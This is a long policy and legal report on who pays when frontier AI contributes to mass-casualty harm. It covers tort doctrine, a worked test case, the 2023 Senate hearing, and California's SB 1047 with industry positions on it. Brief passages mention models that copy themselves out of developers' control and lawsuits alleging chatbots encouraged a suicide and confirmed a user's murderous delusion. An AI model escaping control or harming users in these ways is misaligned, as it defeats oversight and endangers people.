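# Industry and investor positions on liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI

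## What the law says now, and the kinds of liability rule proposed

Liability for catastrophic harm from frontier AI concerns who pays when one of the most capable AI models contributes to mass deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Legislators call the companies that train such models frontier developers, and usually define them by the computing power or money used in training, or by revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the usual examples. Catastrophic harm, which some bills call "critical harm", means harm above a threshold set in a bill, such as 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Since 2023, founders, investors and AI companies have argued over whether developers should be liable for such harm, under what conditions, and up to what amount. Most of the debate has been American and has concerned particular bills.

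Courts would apply tort law, the mostly judge-made state law under which an injured person sues whoever caused the injury. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, pointed out in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that tort liability applies to every activity unless a statute removes it, and that no statute removes it for software. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) reached the same conclusion about AI developers in *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a primer for the research organization RAND. A liability bill therefore either expands or reduces what victims can already claim.

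A hypothetical case helps in comparing the rules. Someone with no connection to a frontier developer uses its model in an attack that kills 200 people and does $3 billion of damage. The developer had carelessly released the model without a safeguard against misuse that most of its competitors had installed, because its staff thought the risk was small. It was not reckless, which would have meant knowing of a serious danger and going ahead anyway. The attacker is dead or penniless, so the victims' families and the owners of the damaged property sue the developer.

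### Negligence, step by step

Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care. Lawyers usually break the claim into duty, breach, cause and injury, and the plaintiff must show that each is more likely than not, according to a Lawfare article on suits against AI developers.

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care. By default, everyone owes other people reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property. But judges exempt whole classes of conduct when they think exposure to lawsuits would do the community more harm than good. A car dealer has no duty to check that a buyer holds a driver's license. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled that employers owed no duty to the households of workers who caught Covid-19 on the job and brought it home. The developer in the test case would seek a similar exemption, arguing that selling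 access to a general-purpose model is ordinary commerce. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale and was lead author of the RAND primer, accepts that judges may need to dismiss many weak claims early on this ground, but does not think it should give developers blanket protection (*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The duty is also limited mainly to physical injury and property damage. It covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. If the attack takes down a power grid, a factory whose machines burn out has a claim, but a shop that only loses a week's sales usually does not. Some of the $3 billion may well be purely financial loss.

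A jury normally decides whether a developer breached its duty by failing to do what a reasonable developer would have done. Courts give great weight to industry practice, so a precaution that most competitors take becomes strong evidence against a company that skips it. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey list practices that developers would be wise to adopt for this reason: testing models for dangerous capabilities, monitoring customers' use for signs of danger, and guarding the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Breaking a safety statute or an industry standard can also be evidence of negligence (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024), so a safety law can matter in a damages suit even if it has no liability clause.

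The plaintiffs' best fact in the test case is the missing safeguard. Without such a clear benchmark, they would have a harder time because norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, as Axios noted in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (August 2026). Plaintiffs in that position look for evidence from inside the company. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after what they say was encouragement from ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch ahead of Google.

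A court can sometimes find fault even though nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its outputs. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. Ramakrishnan would make this kind of inference a legal doctrine, so that a plaintiff who shows that a model plainly malfunctioned could reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. This wouldn't help much in the test case, where the model may have worked correctly but followed the wrong person's instructions.

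The plaintiffs must next prove causation, which is where claims over third-party misuse (harm that someone outside the company does with its model) are most likely to fail. They must first show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. The developer will reply that the attacker would have got round the safeguard anyway, or could have used a rival's model. Even if the plaintiffs succeed on this point, courts may treat the attacker's deliberate act as an intervening cause that ends the developer's responsibility, as Arnold (2023) warned in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI. Victims would then have a claim only against the attackers, who have no money to pay damages.

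Modern doctrine leans the other way. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of case law that many American judges follow, a person can be careless by acting in a way that "foreseeably combines with or permits" someone else's wrongdoing. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, found this so obvious that it hardly seemed to deserve its own section. For example, a man who hands his car keys to a friend he knows is drunk has been careless toward a pedestrian the friend runs down.

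The car keys are an easy case because the danger was obvious. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey found that most American courts impose liability for negligently enabling another person's harmful act if that act was reasonably foreseeable. But some courts require the act to have been especially foreseeable, and some refuse to impose liability even then. They would not be surprised if states split over AI as they have over guns.

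A developer's own safety work counts against it on this point. Ramakrishnan records that OpenAI reported in June 2026 that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. A company that has published such a finding would struggle to convince a jury that a biological attack came as a surprise. It could still argue, with some force, that nothing of the kind had ever happened before. RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, which examines criminal hacks of self-driving cars, expects foreseeability to depend on whether anyone already knew that the same weakness had been exploited before. On that reasoning, victims of a second attack would have a better case than victims of the first.

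Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and investor, argued in June 2024 that liability should attach to particular applications rather than to the general model underneath them. Ramakrishnan, who cites him, says that exempting developers from all liability for misuse is indefensible in doctrine and in principle.

If the plaintiffs prove all this, the court orders the developer to pay them damages. How much it owes depends partly on the state. In states where each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the blame, if the jury assigns 80 percent to the attacker and the rest to the developer, the developer owes $600 million of the $3 billion. Under joint and several liability, which Arnold asked Congress to establish for AI, the plaintiffs could collect the full amount from the developer, which would then have to recover the attacker's share from the attacker. The plaintiffs probably could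 not get punitive damages, an extra sum that punishes especially bad conduct, because ordinary carelessness does not normally justify them. A large enough award might bankrupt the developer, in which case it would be "judgment-proof" for the amount it could not pay, and the threat of damages would deter too little.

So the families have a real claim but can't predict the result. They and others would sue in many states at once, under different rules. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect the cost and risk to give a developer or its insurer strong reason to settle before any verdict.

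### Products liability and strict liability

Plaintiffs would also try theories that don't require them to prove carelessness. Products liability makes commercial sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. If a manufacturing error makes one item defective, the maker is liable however careful it was. But when the flaw is in the design of a whole product line, some courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect, and others ask whether a safer design would have been worth its cost, which is close to a negligence test. A dangerous AI model will nearly always raise a question of design, since every copy has the same flaw.

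Courts have not settled whether a model is a product. According to Ramakrishnan, no state court has clearly decided whether software counts as a product or a service, though the first court to face the question for an AI system was willing to treat it as a product. Arnold wanted Congress to declare AI systems products. Even then, because products liability applies to commercial sale and distribution, it would not cover models that a company uses only internally, stolen models, or many of the models that developers release for anyone to download. Whether the 200 families could use it would depend on how the attacker got the model. They would also have to persuade the court that a model that did what its user asked was defective because it lacked a safeguard.

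Under strict liability in the full sense, a company is liable for the harm it causes however careful it was. A company that blasts rock near houses, for example, pays for any damage the blasting does. The current Restatement applies this rule to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Ramakrishnan sees two obstacles to applying it to AI. First, courts apply the rule to people who carry on a dangerous activity and have generally refused to extend it to those who sell the dangerous thing. In gun cases, they have said that the danger lies in the misuse, not the sale. Second, as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities, it gets harder to call the activity uncommon.

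Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, reaches a similar conclusion. He told Axios that he thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI companies under current law, at least if they see AI as useful to society. He added that negligence law can still push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who has written at length on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law falls short because it requires provable negligence and tightly restricts punitive damages. He proposes strict liability and a wider, more flexible use of punitive damages. He says that other legal scholars dispute his description of current law only at the margin, but that his remedies are much more controversial.

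The dispute over the remedy is about who should bear the cost of an activity that benefits people who never pay for it. An English judge made the case for strict liability in 1880, in a suit over a dangerous machine. He said the machine "ought to be suppressed" if the profits from using it could not cover the damage it did. Ramakrishnan answers with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to rob a crypto wallet. Hardly anyone would make the developer pay for the theft. If developers had to pay for every such misuse but collected only a fraction of the value of good tutoring, they would make their models refuse far too often. Weil replies that governments should subsidize AI's unpaid benefits separately and let developers bear all the costs. Ramakrishnan points out that a general subsidy would not change the incentive to refuse a particular request.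 Only a subsidy for each useful capability would offset that incentive, and he thinks a legislature is unlikely to enact one.

A narrower proposal avoids the problem of the programming tutor. Arnold recommended strict liability for attacks on critical infrastructure, for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for harm from models that act on their own, for instance by copying themselves out of the developer's control. He also asked Congress to consider it for malicious use of stolen or openly released models. Ramakrishnan objects to narrow versions too, because courts would have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous, and no sharp line separates finding flaws in software from attacking it. That objection is weaker against a rule for infrastructure attacks and weapons, which depends on the type of harm and doesn't require courts to classify capabilities.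 His other objection still applies, because a developer might do more good than harm by releasing a powerful hacking tool that defenders need, and strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm anyway.

Under strict liability, the families in the test case no longer have to prove that the developer was careless. They still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack, and unless the statute addresses the point, the developer can argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. If the families succeed, the developer owes damages even if it installed every safeguard known to the industry.

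### What courts have decided so far

As of mid-2026, no court was known to have ruled on a developer's liability for a catastrophe. The American Law Institute, the body of judges, lawyers and professors that writes the Restatements, announced its project on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* in 2024. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the drafting with Ramakrishnan, said at the time that there was not yet enough case law to restate. Plaintiffs have since filed suits, nearly all over harm to individual chatbot users. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss a case against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot companion service, over a teenager's suicide. The company and Google agreed to settle that case and four related ones in January 2026, so no appeals court will rule on them.

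In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI. The closest to the test case may be one that First County Bank brought in December 2025, over a man who killed his mother, allegedly after ChatGPT had confirmed his delusion that she was conspiring against him. Like the 200 victims in the test case, the mother was not the one using the product. But hers was one death, and the bank claims that the chatbot itself behaved badly, whereas an attacker who sets out to kill needs only a model that follows his instructions.

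Under a 2025 California statute, defendants cannot escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

### The rules a legislature can choose

Readers of these bills most need to distinguish damages from civil penalties. A company pays damages to the people it has harmed, in proportion to the harm. It pays a civil penalty to the state for breaking a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt, and usually up to a maximum fixed in the statute. If a law allowed a penalty of $1 million for the developer's lapse in the test case, the state would collect one three-thousandth of the damage and the families would get none of that money. A limit on penalties does not limit damages, though summaries of bills call both kinds of limit "caps".

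A duty of care enforced by an attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, requires the same reasonable care as negligence law but differs in who can go to court. The attorney general can act before any harm occurs if the statute allows it, and can also decide not to act. The families could not sue under such a statute. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, unless the statute abolished it, and could cite a breach of the statutory duty as evidence.

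A private right of action lets harmed people sue under a statute themselves, without waiting for an official to act. California created one in 2025 for certain injuries from companion chatbots. A bill that omits this right, or rules out private suits under the act, normally leaves tort claims intact, although it is easy to mistake for a grant of immunity. A private right of action determines who may sue, whereas strict liability determines what they have to prove, and a legislature can enact either without the other.

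Immunity bars the damages claim. In the test case, a judge would dismiss the families' suit before they saw any of the developer's internal documents, and the loss would stay with them, their insurers and the taxpayer. The state might still collect a civil penalty. Many immunities have an exception for reckless or intentional conduct, but this would not help these families because the developer was only careless.

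A safe harbor protects a company from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes as a "carrot" an exchange in which companies accept outside audits and disclose what they are doing in return for protection from suits. A serious argument for this exchange is that the prospect of tort suits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, because whatever they write down may later reach a jury. Ramakrishnan, a critic of immunity, concedes this point but proposes regulation before release instead, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

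The harder a safe harbor's conditions are to meet, the more it differs from immunity. If the developer in the test case could qualify by publishing a safety plan, it might publish one, omit the safeguard anyway and owe the families nothing. If it had to pass an audit that would catch the omission, it would have to add the safeguard or lose the protection. Legislators can also attach a safe harbor to a stricter rule than today's. Arnold suggested strict liability for developers whose models criminals steal or download, with an exemption for developers who apply and qualify.

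Federal preemption, by which federal law displaces state law, can give developers immunity even if the statute never uses that word. Tort law is mostly state law, so if Congress displaced state claims without replacing them with a federal claim, the families could not sue the developers. A federal "floor" allows stricter state rules, while a "ceiling" blocks them. Whether either one affects tort claims depends on its wording, so Arnold asked for a clause expressly preserving state remedies. He also asked Congress to say that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not cover generative AI. He thinks the better reading of the law already excludes generative AI, because a model produces its text rather than merely hosting someone else's.

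A cap on damages lets people sue but limits the total the defendant must pay, as Congress has done for nuclear power. With a cap of $1 billion, the developer in the test case would pay at most a third of the $3 billion, leaving nothing for the deaths. A cap can be combined with either negligence or strict liability, and a company may well prefer strict liability with a low cap to negligence without a cap.

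Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that developers can pay if they are found liable. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) compares it to the insurance that drivers must carry, which guarantees victims a minimum amount of money. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that insurers could also make developers more careful if the mandate were well designed. But liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is liable, so the insurer would owe victims nothing if they failed to prove causation or if the developer had immunity.

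Under no-fault compensation, the "net" in the title of the Americans for Responsible Innovation report, a fund pays victims whether or not anyone was to blame. The 200 families would get their money sooner and without a trial. The effect on the developer's incentives would depend on who pays into the fund and whether a careless company has to pay in more than a careful one.

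## From calls for licences to California's SB 1047, 2023 to 2024

On May 16, 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee and asked the senators to regulate his industry. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), recommends that the government consider requiring a license or registration to develop and release models above a certain capability threshold, but it makes no proposal on liability.

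Under licensing, a company needs an agency's permission before it acts, and the agency can withdraw it. In the test case, an agency that checked for standard safeguards might have stopped the release, and the attack might never have happened. But if the agency had approved the release, the families would have received no compensation through licensing.

At the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules they would impose. Altman said he would create an agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, require models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and require audits by independent experts. Senator Jon Ossoff then asked how a law could define the models that need a license. Altman said computing power was the easiest measure, but he would prefer a list of capabilities, such as helping to create new biological agents.

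Altman's answers on liability, recorded in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, were much vaguer. Senator Dick Durbin reminded him that he had agreed, on a podcast earlier that year, that Section 230 does not cover generative AI and that developers such as OpenAI should not have full immunity. Asked what followed from that, Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer. He thought a new technology needed a new framework. AI companies bore a lot of responsibility, he said, but so did users and the firms that build products on the models. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether people could sue OpenAI if its tool harmed them, Altman began to say this was outside his expertise, then said companies should have clear responsibility.

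Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because companies usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. He suggested that Congress create a federal private right of action and let people sue. Altman replied, "Can't people sue us?", a question Gizmodo used for its headline, *Altman Asks Lawmakers If ChatGPT Users Can Sue Him*. He added that he thought other laws already allowed such suits and that he would welcome clearer laws. State tort law did allow them, but Hawley wanted a federal claim that would guarantee victims a way into court.

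The transcript shows that Altman asked for licensing far more readily than for liability, although he never asked for protection from lawsuits. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had founded AI companies, had the same priorities. He wanted a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. He warned Hawley that litigation can take a decade or more, but did not want to rule it out.

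Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, saw no need for a new agency and would accept licences only for some kinds of AI. Axios (2023) noted this split with OpenAI in its report on the hearing. Montgomery was the only witness who named a standard of liability. She said IBM had long argued for a standard of reasonable care, at least on Section 230. She also agreed with Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, that a duty of care fitted Hawley's idea of a private right to sue. Three witnesses are a small sample, and only two of them were founders.

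Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, rejected licensing. His June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* argued that executives who called for it stood to gain from a cartel that the government would protect from startups and open-source rivals. Altman had tried to answer that worry in advance by telling the senators that the burden should fall on companies like his and Google, not on small ones. Andreessen also wrote that most of the bad things people could do with AI are already crimes. In the test case, those laws deal with the attacker but leave open what the developer owes. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Andreessen published that October, condemned any slowing of AI on the grounds that it would cost lives. Neither essay proposed a rule on developers' liability.

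In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a short framework for a federal AI law that combined licensing with lawsuits. An independent body would license developers of the most sophisticated general-purpose models. Victims would get a private right of action against AI companies, and Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields social media companies, does not apply to AI. Blumenthal had called that shield a past mistake at the May hearing. But the framework did not say whether victims, such as the families in the test case, would have to prove carelessness. Congress did not enact it.

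### The models and harms that SB 1047 covered

California legislators worked out the details that the senators had left open. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between June 5 and August 22. Under the bill, developers would not have needed a licence to train or release a model, but they would have owed a legal duty of care, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for breaching it.

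The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have applied to a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. No model was known to meet both conditions in June 2024, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the cost threshold, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. A model that was cheap to train would therefore have stayed outside the law, however dangerous it was.

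The bill required developers to guard against "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The same thresholds applied if a model acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill did not define "mass casualties".

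A developer was not responsible for harm caused by information from its model if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same information in public sources. It was also not responsible for harm caused by other software combined with the model if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm.

### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol that set out its tests, its safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The developer had to publish a copy, redacted to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information,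 and give the attorney general the full version on request.

Before releasing a model, or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, it could not release the model or use it in these ways. Because these duties covered internal use, they reached some conduct that products liability, with its focus on commercial sale, would miss.

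Once a model was in use, SB 1047 would have required its developer to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, to pay for an independent audit every year.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would consider the quality of its protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated its own risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A plaintiff's lawyer would raise much the same points before a jury in a negligence case. But under the bill a developer could not argue that it owed no duty at all, which is its opening defense in an ordinary tort suit.

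### Models that other people modify

Users copy, adapt and build on AI models, so the drafters had to decide when the original developer's responsibility ended. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. Otherwise, the original developer had to take reasonable care that copies of its model did not cause or enable critical harm. This duty covered both unmodified copies and copies that others had combined with other software.

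The shutdown requirement was narrower, covering only copies that the developer controlled. A company that let anyone download its model therefore did not have to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers.

A late amendment left a gap in the bill, apparently by mistake. In the June version, any copy fine-tuned below the computing threshold still counted as a "derivative" of the original model. In the final text, such a copy counted only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out cheap fine-tuning, which an attacker might use to remove a model's safeguards. A court might well have interpreted the bill to cover such fine-tuning anyway, since it also required developers to assess the risks of later modifications and listed the removal of safeguards among them.

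### How the bill changed between March and August

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the earliest version in the table, dated March 20, six weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. The June version is the one the Assembly privacy committee considered on June 18, including the committee's proposed amendments.

| | March 20 | June 18 | As passed |
|---|---|---|---|
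| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or similar expected performance | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power | As in June, with a $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models |
| Main standard | Developer can "reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or else must add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | Reasonable care |
| What the developer signs | Safety determination under penalty of perjury | Annual certification of compliance | Annual statement of compliance |
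| State regulator | Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology | The same division under a five-member board, in the Government Operations Agency | Nine-member board, no division |
| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor from 2028 | Every year from 2026 |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of development cost without labor, 30 percent for a repeat | The same | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for a repeat |
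| Harm or imminent threat needed for that penalty | No | No | Yes |

The perjury clause belonged to an early scheme that required developers to decide, before training, whether they could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability with some margin for safety. A developer that ruled one out certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so the careless but honest staff in the test case would not have committed it. A developer that made a good-faith error counted as compliant if it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. In June the Assembly committee proposed to drop the exemption for models that developers had judged safe. The final text required a yearly statement signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and it did not mention perjury.

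The regulator lost more power than the table shows. Under the March text, a developer that could not certify its model as safe had to implement all applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division, along with industry best practice. Omitting a safeguard that competitors commonly used could by itself have broken the law. The final text required developers only to "consider" such guidance. The Government Operations Agency would have written regulations on audits and on which models the law covered, and the new board would have had to approve changes to the list of covered models. Developers would have sent safety protocols, compliance statements and incident reports to the attorney general.

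The change to "reasonable care" shifted attention from the model to the developer's conduct. A company required to give reasonable assurance about its model could fail despite serious effort if the assurance turned out to be weak. Under reasonable care, it would have to defend only its own conduct, by a standard courts have long applied. The difference may have been small in practice, because even the June version allowed any risk that was not "unreasonable". The final text also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban did not mention care, so a careful developer could in principle still have broken it.

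The new limit on suing before harm occurs applied to the large penalty but not to injunctions. In the March and June versions, the attorney general could seek that penalty for any violation. According to both committees, other remedies, such as damages and an order to shut the model down, were available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though their summaries leave unclear whether that limit also covered ordinary injunctions. Under the final text, the attorney general could collect the penalty only for a violation from 2026 onward that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, for example to make a developer write the protocol it had failed to write.

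### The test case under the final text

If the developer's model was large enough for the bill to apply, and the release and the attack both happened after the start of 2026, whether the bill covered the harm would depend on the kind of attack. If the attacker used a biological weapon, 200 deaths would surely count as mass casualties. In a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, the $3 billion of damage would be six times the threshold, but the attorney general would have to show that the model had carried out the attack or given precise instructions for it. Any other attack would have to fit the category for comparably grave harms, and the developer would dispute that it did.

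The developer might then argue that the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. That argument would have worked if the other source was a library or a search engine, but not if it was a rival's frontier model, because the exception covered only information available from sources other than covered models. This limit would have weakened a defense that is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs in ordinary negligence cases.

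Breach would probably be the easiest part to prove, because most competitors had installed the safeguard that the developer left out, and the bill specifically made that comparison relevant. The developer could argue that it sincerely believed the risk was small, but a sincere belief can still be careless, and the court would look at how well the developer had investigated the risk.

To obtain the penalty, the attorney general would have to prove that the violation caused the deaths or damage, and the developer could dispute this as in a negligence suit. The developer would find it harder to argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because the purpose of the duty was to stop models from enabling such attacks. The attorney general might also avoid the dispute over causation by relying on the other ground for the penalty, an imminent threat to public safety.

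Even a complete victory would bring in little money compared with the damage. If the computing power for training had cost $100 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation would be $10 million, or one three-hundredth of the $3 billion. If it had cost $1 billion, the maximum would be $100 million. The money would go into a state fund for law enforcement.

The attorney general could also sue for "monetary damages", with no percentage limit. In the March and June versions of the bill, these were damages for the people harmed. The final text omits that wording, so the court would have had to decide whose losses the attorney general could claim and who would receive the money. Punitive damages were also available, but only under California's general rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud.

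The families could not have sued under the bill, which gave employees a limited right to go to court over retaliation but gave harmed members of the public no private right of action. The bill preserved every remedy under existing law, so the families could still have brought the negligence claim they have today, for the full amount of their losses. They would have had better evidence of carelessness, including the developer's published protocol and audit reports, but would still have had to prove causation.

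The bill voided contracts that shifted liability under it onto customers. It also let courts make affiliated companies pay if the group had purposely and unreasonably arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery. Neither clause would help if the whole group lacked the money to pay. The bill did not require developers to carry insurance.

SB 1047 therefore did not impose strict liability, and it did not make developers automatically liable for whatever users did with their models.

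### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill on May 21, 2024, by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the final version on August 28 by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill lost support in the Senate over a summer in which both sides lobbied heavily and amendments softened several of its terms.

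Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29. He objected that the bill targeted models based on their size and cost rather than the risk of how people used them. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* summarizes his reasoning that the bill would miss small models in high-risk settings and overregulate large models in harmless ones. Newsom wrote in his veto message that this could give the public "a false sense of security". He accepted that California might need to act without Congress.

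The first half of that objection is persuasive, because the $100 million threshold would have excluded a cheap but dangerous model. Altman had also told the Senate that capability was a more accurate test than computing power. The second half is less so. Developers of large models would have faced paperwork and audits regardless of how customers used the models, but the duty of care covered only harms on the scale of mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Newsom based his veto on which models the bill covered, not on its liability terms.

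Overriding the veto required a two-thirds vote in each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received in August. The legislature did not override the veto.

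## Who backed and who fought SB 1047, and their arguments

In mid-August 2024, two weeks before the final votes, none of the major AI companies supported SB 1047, as Lovely reported in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). But on August 21, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. On August 26, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote on X that California should probably pass it, though he found the decision difficult. He compared AI to other products regulated because they may endanger the public, and did not discuss liability.

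The strongest support came from academics. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership*. Brice (2024) reports in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* that a few founders agreed, including Simon Last of the software company Notion.

### Investors and startup founders

Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm, ran the most intense campaign against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website the firm set up with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would expose startups to civil and criminal liability and disadvantage open models, and that criminal law already dealt with the dangers. The firm wanted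 regulation to reduce bad outcomes without restricting innovation, but it did not say who should pay after a catastrophe.

Y Combinator, which funds and trains new startups, organized a letter from founders in June. The founders warned of jail for developers, an exodus from California and a de facto ban on open-source AI. Much of the letter appears in Wiener's July 1 reply, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), in which he complained that neither Y Combinator nor a16z had sent him a detailed alternative. Goldman (2024) reports in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* that Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, dismissed a list of the bill's supporters as "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with catastrophic risk.

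### AI companies and trade groups

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in an August 21 letter to Wiener. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that frontier models raise questions of national security and competitiveness that belong to the federal government. He did not mention negligence, damages or the right to sue. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. Wiener was nearly right, though Kwon did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols against weapons risks, but not to the protocols themselves.

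Google's head of AI policy, Alice Friend, wrote to legislators in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). An Assembly committee later listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. Meta told Wiener that the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development, ThePrint reported. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law.

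The trade groups attacked the liability terms more directly than the companies did. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill from the start, telling senators on March 26 that AI safety was already a federal matter (CalChamber, 2024). On September 6, it and 13 other groups asked Newsom for a veto, objecting to "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" (CalChamber, 2024). The signatories included the National Venture Capital Association and TechNet, a technology lobby whose members included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic, however, had just cautiously commended the bill to Newsom.

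### Anthropic's proposal for "deterrence"

In June Amodei said on a podcast that the bill came too early, and that the industry should first reach a consensus on how to manage the risks. On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if the legislature made a long list of changes.

Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to rely less on enforcement before harm and more on liability after it. Under its proposal, any company whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what the plan contained. Before a catastrophe, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or carry out its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the plan when deciding whether the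 company had taken reasonable care. If the plan fell short of best practice in a way that materially contributed to the disaster, the company would share liability, even if the disaster was an attack by an outsider.

Anthropic argued that courts rightly don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse destructive requests. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them.

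In the test case, the developer could have published a plan that omitted the safeguard, and followed it. The state could not have acted before the release unless it could show an imminent danger. After the attack, the omission would count heavily against the developer because most of its competitors had installed the safeguard. The families would have stronger evidence but no new right to sue. Anthropic described its version of the bill as mostly a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, and did not ask for a private right of action, strict liability or compulsory insurance.

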